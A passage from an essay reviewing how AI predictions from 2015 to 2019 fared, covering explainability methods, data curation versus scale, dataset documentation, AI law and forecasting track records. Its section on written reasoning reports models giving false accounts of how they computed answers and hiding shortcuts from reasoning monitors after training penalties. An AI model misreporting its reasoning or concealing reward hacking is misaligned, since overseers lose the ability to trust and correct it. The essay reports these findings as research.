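Caruana's best-known example was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. As Lipton explains, they did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to prioritize care would have given them less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. A trial on patients might have exposed it, but only by harming some of them. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

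LeCun also argued from history. At the same conference, Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy because practitioners did not understand why many of their methods worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions had "almost always preceded" the theory that explained them. If deep learning followed that pattern, people would use it widely before they understood it.

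### Maps of the pixels that mattered

The first popular explanation methods produced saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. The simplest maps colour each pixel according to its gradient, which is how much the score for "dog" changes with that pixel's brightness. Backpropagation can compute these gradients. If the score is 3 times the first pixel minus 2 times the second, the gradients are 3 and −2, so the first pixel has the stronger effect and brightening the second lowers the score.

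Plain gradients can miss important pixels. Suppose that the score equals a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and that extra brightness then makes no difference. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole range from a blank baseline to the actual value:

importance = (actual value − baseline) × average gradient between them

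In this example, the gradient is 1 for half of the range and 0 for the other half. The pixel's importance is therefore (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM combines the two. Researchers often judged such methods by eye and found a map convincing if it outlined the object in the image, such as a dog.

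Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing learned was left. A map that explains the trained network should then change a great deal. To measure the change, they ranked the pixels in the old and new maps by importance and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

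| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| GradCAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The map barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | The map barely changed |
| Integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the map no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues drew a comparison with CT scans, arguing that if an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

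The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. The integrated gradients method multiplies the average gradient by the input, so the original picture remains visible in the map even if the gradients are meaningless. In both cases, a radiologist might see an outlined tumour and wrongly conclude that the network had based its diagnosis on it.

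Whether guided backpropagation passed sanity checks turned out to depend on the images used. When an image contains one prominent object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the right object and passed. So guided backpropagation can provide real information about a network, but a plausible map is still poor evidence that it has done so, because nobody has a set of correct maps for comparison.

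### What DARPA found out about users

DARPA's programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built explainable systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed deep networks so that they would learn features people could recognise. Others improved simpler kinds of model, or fitted a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. DARPA planned to judge the results by their effect on people, comparing users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none.

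The programme assumed that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain. Caruana made the same assumption in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* and thought this trade-off limited how accurate a model hospitals could safely use. One of DARPA's own results showed that the trade-off was not universal. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, reports on a technique that checks whether a network's evidence for a decision resembles the evidence it saw in training. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

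The roughly 12,700 people who took part in the programme's studies preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which supports Caruana, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. These findings weaken the idea that users would insist on explanations, because people may like having a reason without finding it useful enough to give up a better tool.

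### Features and circuits

Saliency maps show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not how the network uses them. Later researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and circuits, which are the connections through which features affect one another and the output.

Single units are often a poor place to look, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In a common version, training minimises

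error = (original activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × total feature activity

The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises using many features at once, and researchers set λ to control the weight of this penalty. They then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "Texas".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut, a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

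The researchers tested the proposed circuit by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted from the circuit. Correctly predicting the effect of a change inside the model is much better evidence for the circuit than a plausible picture.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. The second network copies the original imperfectly, so some of the computation is missing from the circuits. The method also does not explain why a transformer attends to one word and not another. An expert needed hours to make sense of a circuit even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a working AI agent may read and write many thousands of words.

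### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models seem easier to interpret, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for mistakes and signs of cheating. The text has a clear advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because it feeds back into the model and can be part of the calculation that produces the answer.

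Part of the calculation still happens inside the network, and a model's account of it can be false. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, one set of features computed a rough total near 92, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used.

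That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

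Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make the text cleaner but even less informative about the model's behaviour. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

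### Where the law requires an explanation

The dispute over the GDPR ended in February 2025, at least for automated credit scores. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a score calculated by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

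The ruling does not require anyone to understand a neural network's circuits. In Lipton's terms, the court asked for a useful explanation of one decision, not a transparent model. It suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which a company can find out by running the model again with, say, a higher income. It also ruled that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

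The EU's AI Act adds a second right, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may mainly be used when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, it is unclear how much the article adds to the GDPR, but it is still useful.

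It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but not the sections that define high-risk systems, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The National Law Review says those sections will apply to uses such as hiring, education and credit from 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions involving high-risk systems before any system legally counts as high-risk. The consumer organisation BEUC complained in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people still get no insight into why an algorithm decided against them.

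From December 2027, developers of these systems will also have to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. This requirement is close to the condition of use that people expected in 2017, but it will come ten years later and apply only to certain uses.

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which has affected which models they use. Lipton notes that FICO, the credit scoring company, chose a simple statistical method partly because people could interpret it. American medical regulation is closer to LeCun's position. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for medical images, and it mainly requires evidence that they are safe and effective. Some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently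 review the basis for its recommendations, but this does not apply to software that analyses images.

### More than a billion users

As Tunkelang forecast, pressure for explanations grew in 2018, when the GDPR took effect and DARPA began its formal evaluations, and explainable AI became an established field. Lawrence was right that people in health care would focus more on interpretability, but health regulators never made it a general requirement.

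Cosma's call for transparent deep learning models went largely unanswered. *Ten years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2023) said that deep networks were still "not easily interpretable" and that researchers understood very little about why they worked. By then ChatGPT was popular, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Opacity may have slowed adoption in some hospitals and banks, but it did not prevent widespread use. The AAAS organisers had been careful to say that opacity would matter if public acceptance depended on understanding, which for most purposes it did not.

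The expectation was based on cases where a model makes a decision about someone, such as a diagnosis, a prison sentence or a loan. The person affected usually cannot check the result, so the reasons for it matter a great deal. Most people who use a chatbot, however, can read the letter it drafted or run the program it wrote, and ignore the result if it is bad. Checking the output is often easier than understanding the model, which fits LeCun's argument about testing.

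LeCun therefore better predicted how people would use deep learning. It is less certain that testing is enough to make it safe, and Google's accident gives some support to Caruana's side of the debate. A test that counted only the shortcuts mentioned explicitly in the model's output would have recorded a 61% improvement.

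## Predictions that datasets would matter more than models

In 2017 and 2018, several practitioners argued that the field paid too much attention to networks and too little to the data used to train them. They made three claims that people often confused: that more data would improve models, that better-chosen data would improve them, and that developers needed to document where their data came from. Someone could accept one claim without accepting the others. For example, a person who believed in sheer quantity had little reason to spend money on cleaning data.

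### 300 million photographs

Networks had grown larger and graphics chips more powerful every year since 2012, but most vision researchers still trained on ImageNet's million or so pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained on an internal Google collection of 300 million. Software had labelled these images using clues such as web text, links between pages and users' behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong, and the software sometimes confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

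Training a 101-layer network on the collection took two months on 50 graphics chips. The researchers then adapted the network to other tasks. On COCO, a test of locating objects in pictures, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet alone to 37.4 with both collections. They also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images, and found that performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

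score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in images therefore adds the same number of points, b. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, with COCO scores rising by about 3 points for 152 layers and 1.9 for 50. In an earlier study, the gains had leveled off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small.

The improvement was modest for 250 times as many images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, reducing the error rate by about 8%. Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, because they had chosen their training settings based on experience with a million images.

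Sun and colleagues hoped that others would build larger datasets and thought self-supervised learning had a bright future. They were right about both. CLIP, which performed so well on unfamiliar images, was trained on an even larger collection. In language, GPT-3's training data of 300 billion words and word fragments seemed enormous in 2020, but by 2024 anyone could download a collection 50 times that size. Sun and colleagues were also right that a huge collection could be useful even if nobody had checked its labels by hand.

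### A few hundred thousand hours of speech

In January 2018, while explaining why his speech recognition forecast had failed, Brundage suggested that it might have come true with "a bigger push on the data front". Speech datasets had stayed at about 20,000 hours of transcribed audio. Baidu's scaling results suggested that more data would help, but he thought nobody would know until researchers had "(perhaps) a few hundred thousand hours of data or more". He was guessing how large an experiment would have to be without predicting its result, and he admitted that he knew little about the subject.

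OpenAI ran an experiment of that size four years later. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained a system called Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts, and the rest covered other languages and translation into English. The usual score is

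word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

To measure the effect of quantity, they trained the same medium-sized model on different amounts of the data:

| Hours of audio, all languages | Error rate, English | Error rate, multilingual test |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
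| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first sixteenfold increase in data cut the English error rate by 64%. The final 12.5-fold increase cut it by only 9%, though it cut the multilingual error rate by 20%. More data clearly helped, and for English most of the benefit had come by 54,000 hours. Brundage's figure was still a good one, because researchers needed the full collection to see how much the gains had shrunk.

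Radford and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the flattening. The model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use all the audio, or it may have had few mistakes left to fix. The second reason has some support, because professional transcribers working without software beat the best version of Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point on 25 recordings. But Whisper still got 36% of the words wrong in meetings recorded with a distant microphone, which are harder to transcribe.

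The variety of the training audio mattered as well as its quantity. An older system trained on clearly read audiobooks matched Whisper on that kind of speech, with both getting 2.7% of words wrong. On 13 other sets of recordings, the older system's error rate averaged 29.3%, compared with Whisper's 12.8%.

In 2015, Baidu's speech researchers suspected that a general system had little room left to improve on clean, read speech. By 2021 the best error rate on their test had fallen from 5.3% to 1.4%, which made their expectation less accurate than Brundage's remark.

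*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) cites Whisper as a sign that scale and diversity can replace careful curation, but this is only partly right, because OpenAI did a good deal of filtering. It removed transcripts written by other speech recognition programs, which often had no commas or were entirely in capitals. It also trained an early model, looked for sources where that model made many errors, and had people inspect the largest of them. Many had incomplete or badly aligned transcripts.

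### "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, made the best-known case for choosing data carefully. His November 2017 essay *Software 2.0* compared training a network to compiling source code into a program that a computer can run. In his comparison, the dataset and the rough design of the network are the source code, and the trained weights are the finished program.

Karpathy argued that network designs and training software were becoming standard products, so most of the remaining work lay in "curating, growing, massaging and cleaning labeled datasets". If a network failed on a rare case, its developers would add labelled examples of that case instead of writing new code. He expected teams to split into many "2.0 programmers" who would edit the data and a few traditional programmers who would maintain the tools. He also wanted new tools, such as an editor that flags images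 with suspicious labels.

Karpathy's essay also predicted that many of tomorrow's programmers would collect, clean and label data rather than maintain complicated software, in a passage that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) reproduced. Pete Warden, an engineer at Google, agreed. In *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (2017), he said he saw teams replacing hand-written logic with deep learning every day, across hundreds of projects.

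### How a web page gets into a training set

Karpathy had labelled data in mind, but language models learn mostly from unlabelled web text, and developers found that this needed curating too. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive that has been saving copies of web pages since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how the company Hugging Face turned 96 of its snapshots into a training set:

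1. A program extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other clutter.
2. A blocklist removes adult sites, and a classifier keeps pages that are probably in English.
3. Simple rules remove pages that are very repetitive or don't resemble ordinary prose. This left about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments.
4. Another program removes near-copies within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.
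5. Further rules catch other signs of junk. A page goes, for example, if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This left 15 trillion tokens.

Comparing every pair of pages to find near-copies would take far too long, so Hugging Face used a shortcut called MinHash. The program lists every run of five words on a page, converts each run into a number with a scrambling formula, and keeps only the smallest number. If two pages have a fraction s of their runs in common, their smallest numbers match with probability s. The program repeats this with 112 formulas, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in any group:

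chance of counting as copies = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This separates similar pages from dissimilar ones quite sharply. Two pages that share half their runs have a 5% chance of counting as copies. The chance rises to 77% if they share three-quarters of their runs and to more than 99.9% if they share nine-tenths.

Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all the snapshots at once, which hardly helped, although it had seemed obviously better. In one of the oldest snapshots, this removed 90% of the text, including pages that reappeared in later snapshots. The 10% that remained was worse than what had been removed, with more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. Removing copies within each snapshot separately worked much better.

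They also made a smaller set, FineWeb-Edu, by choosing pages for their educational value. A language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained a classifier that took much less compute to run to imitate those grades. They ran it on the whole collection and kept every page that scored at least 3, which left less than a tenth of the text.

### The same model on different data

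Hugging Face tested each choice by training models that differed only in their data. For models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 350 billion tokens, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

A newer experiment shows how much is left to gain. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that the Chinese company Meituan built from 185 billion saved web pages. Removing exact copies left 41 billion. Blocklists, rules and quality scores from a small model reduced this to 23 billion, and removing near-duplicates with MinHash left 8 billion. A final step compared the pages' meanings to catch those built from the same template, such as thousands of tax calculators that differ only in the place name. This left 6.4 billion pages, and the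 researchers drew a sample from them that favoured useful and varied pages.

They relaxed several popular rules because those rules threw away good pages. One rule removes text with too few alphabetic characters, which catches garbled pages but also mathematics. The traditional settings would have kept 33% of the examined pages, compared with 87% under the new settings.

The researchers then trained the same 3-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens from each of five collections:

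| Training data | Average of ten tests | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1% | 47.2% | 8.2% |
| DCLM | 46.3% | 39.2% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7% | 36.3% | 2.6% |
| Dolma3 | 45.3% | 40.6% | 3.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3% | 28.0% | 3.6% |

Meituan was testing its own product, and more than two-thirds of CuraWeb's lead over DCLM comes from two of the ten tests, MMLU and school mathematics. FineWeb-Edu's MMLU score is also suspiciously low, close to the 25% expected from guessing and well below the 37% that Hugging Face had measured with a smaller model. The result therefore seems to depend on how researchers run the test. With more training, CuraWeb still led DCLM, by just under 2 points after a trillion tokens.

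*Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers a small comparison of the effects of data and model design. It cites NVIDIA's tests of models with 8 billion weights, whose average scores were 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2 depending on which of three filtered web datasets they were trained on. This spread of about 7 points was larger than the gain from the new network component that the paper proposes. All three datasets had already been carefully filtered, so a comparison with raw web text might have shown a wider spread.

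### From labelling images to setting tasks

People did much of the work that Karpathy expected, but increasingly after pretraining. A model that has only learned to continue web text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate and to rank the model's own answers.

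A ranking isn't a score, so OpenAI trained a second network to give each answer a score that agreed with the contractors' choices. The standard formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the second network so that the formula assigns higher probabilities to the contractors' actual choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on a few tens of thousands of well-chosen examples improved instruction following more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

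The most recent kind of data is a task with an automatic check. To teach programming, for instance, someone might take a real project with a bug and write tests that pass only once the bug is gone. The model has to find the fix by trial and error. Writing such tests requires more skill than labelling photographs, and mistakes can do more harm than a wrong label, which spoils only one example, because a careless test can reward a model for cheating every time it tries the task.

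Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts this kind of reinforcement learning among the few truly important new methods of recent years, and says it depends on good datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, attributes most pretraining progress since 2019 to data, but many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning.

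Language models have taken over much of the routine labelling, including grading the sample pages for FineWeb-Edu and CuraWeb. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) used an AI system to design the cleaning procedure. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting collection scored 1.7 points higher than one trained on DCLM.

Karpathy was right about where the field was heading and about how important curation would become to people who build AI, but he expected the datasets to be labelled, and the largest gains came from unlabelled text. His forecast for programmers in general has not come true. Most still maintain ordinary software, and language models now help by writing more of it. He expected networks to replace hand-written code and did not mention that they might write code themselves.

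### Did curation or scale do the work?

A sceptic could reply that all these experiments used small models, and that curation matters less as computing power grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides good evidence for this. It compared filters that kept the best 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a web collection. The strictest filter worked best when computing power was scarce, but lighter ones overtook it as computing power increased.

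Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". They trained models on either a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl or one of five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as it helped. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

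Mohri and colleagues found that even pages with their words in random order usually improved the larger models when added to the training data. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", and a large model can learn that association without learning the scrambled grammar. False statements in good English would be more harmful, but in a small check of four subjects, the researchers found few pages that contradicted the correct answers.

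Their result applies most directly to a developer who is short of text, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample and the model had to train on them many times. It applies less directly to a developer with more good text than it has the compute to process. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat one standard filter at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is 2,000 times the largest known training run, and reaching it would take nearly five years if training runs kept growing at their recent rate of fivefold a year. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection.

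*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks at published models instead of experiments. It attributes more than 100% of the rise in the best models' benchmark scores to greater computing power. But in one comparison of two smaller models with similar scores, the later one used about one-fiftieth of the computing power. Shared technical progress and methods particular to one company contributed about equally to that reduction, and either could include better data.

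Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most "software progress" (getting the same results with less computing power). But it notes that changing some assumptions could alter estimates of this progress almost tenfold.

On this evidence, scale contributed more than curation to the best models' progress. Karpathy's claim still holds, because he was comparing data with network designs, not computing power. Scale also depended on data, since more computing power is of little use without more text to train on. The sceptics are right that a small, perfect collection is unlikely to replace a large one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that small, high-quality sets lack the variety needed for pretraining.

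### Datasheets and trade secrets

Choosing data well is easier if somebody has written down what it contains. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that datasets come with a sheet describing their properties and recommended uses, as even the simplest electronic components do. One of their reasons was a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women. A customer who knew which faces a program had been trained on might have anticipated these errors.

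A datasheet contains answers to several dozen questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. If the data concerns people, it should also record whether they knew about the collection, agreed to it and could later withdraw their consent. Gebru and colleagues wanted a dataset's makers to write the answers themselves instead of automating the task, because the exercise was meant to make them think.

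This was an appeal, not a forecast, so it cannot be wrong as Karpathy's prediction could. It was successful at first. By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying datasheets internally, and Google researchers had proposed a similar document for models, the model card. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each proposal, but its example of practical adoption is the use of model cards on Hugging Face's website. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still urged organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset, which suggests that the practice was not yet universal.

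Gebru and colleagues accurately foresaw the obstacles to datasheets, which take time to prepare and can expose a company to lawsuits or reveal its secrets. Product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions that appeared together, so the researchers spread those questions through the document. They also recognised that people who assemble a dataset from websites often have no way to ask for consent.

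The largest models turned out to have these problems. Penedo and colleagues describe training data as a closely guarded trade secret, even for models such as Llama 3 whose weights anyone can download. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of how it had built the dataset. Companies had less reason to describe their data as evidence grew that it gave them an advantage.

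### Disclosure rules and copyright

Governments have since made some disclosure compulsory, though much less than a full datasheet would contain. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but not individual works. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets online, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal information.

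Lawsuits have done more to establish what data companies may use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, an exception to American copyright law. Judge William Alsup accepted Anthropic's training but not its permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors gave too little evidence that its model harmed their sales. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many cases, so other authors may win.

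These cases concern authors' rights in their books, but Gebru and colleagues had asked about everyone whose information ends up in a dataset. Most of those people hold no copyright valuable enough to justify a lawsuit. FineWeb replaces email and public IP addresses before release, which protects some of them a little, but nobody asked the people mentioned on its billions of pages whether they wanted to be included.

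## Whether recent forecasts of AI repeat the errors

The predictions of 2015 to 2019 suggest five errors that forecasters might still be making:

- They may read a flat score as a flat field, as some people did when progress on ImageNet slowed.
- They may take today's budget as the ceiling, as Pesenti did when he ruled out training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.
- They may name the right direction but the wrong route, as Memisevic did when he expected video to improve language systems.
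- They may present what ought to happen as what will, as people did when they assumed that hospitals and banks would refuse unexplained models because they should.
- They may trust long-range dates because short-range ones did well, although the 2016 survey's respondents did well over six years and were decades out on mathematics.

Patterns in failures are easy to find in hindsight. Forecasts from 2021 onwards are a fairer test of those patterns, since many predicted numbers for dates that have now passed.

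### Low scores that rose quickly

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people made the forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions; MMLU; CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack; and a test of recognising actions in short videos.

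| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score had been 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters expected about 52% by 2025. Google's language model Minerva scored 50.3% three years early, on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. The MMLU result also fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalled that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what any model could do.

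Nobody here was predicting a plateau, but the mistake is similar. People saw a low score and assumed that models had a long way to go. Accuracy points mislead at the bottom of the scale as well as at the top, and a measure called log-odds corrects for both:

progress = log₂(share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers)

Going from 2% to 4% adds 1.03 on this scale, about as much as going from 98% to 99%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he made some of his own slow forecasts because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. But the MATH forecast was too low even on this scale. The forecasters expected a gain of 1.0 in the first year, and the actual gain was 3.8.

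### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. It had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They worked in teams, and there were prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as incentives for accuracy. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

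| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability on average. Steinhardt noticed that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had nearly reached that score around the time those forecasts were due, and the experts may have heard about it sooner, which could explain part of the gap. The tournament also had few AI specialists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only nine answered its question about when advanced AI would arrive.

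Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules, but Brundage had found the same thing with his Atari scores.

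### Forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts of benchmark scores have been much better. For a yearly survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
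| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The organisers updated some of the starting scores during the survey because OpenAI's new o3 model had raised them to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

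The large miss was on Cybench, where forecasts were too low. Some respondents cited how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores, the same mistake forecasters had made on MATH. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts were too high because respondents expected the score to keep climbing until it saturated at around 90%, but it stopped at 81%.

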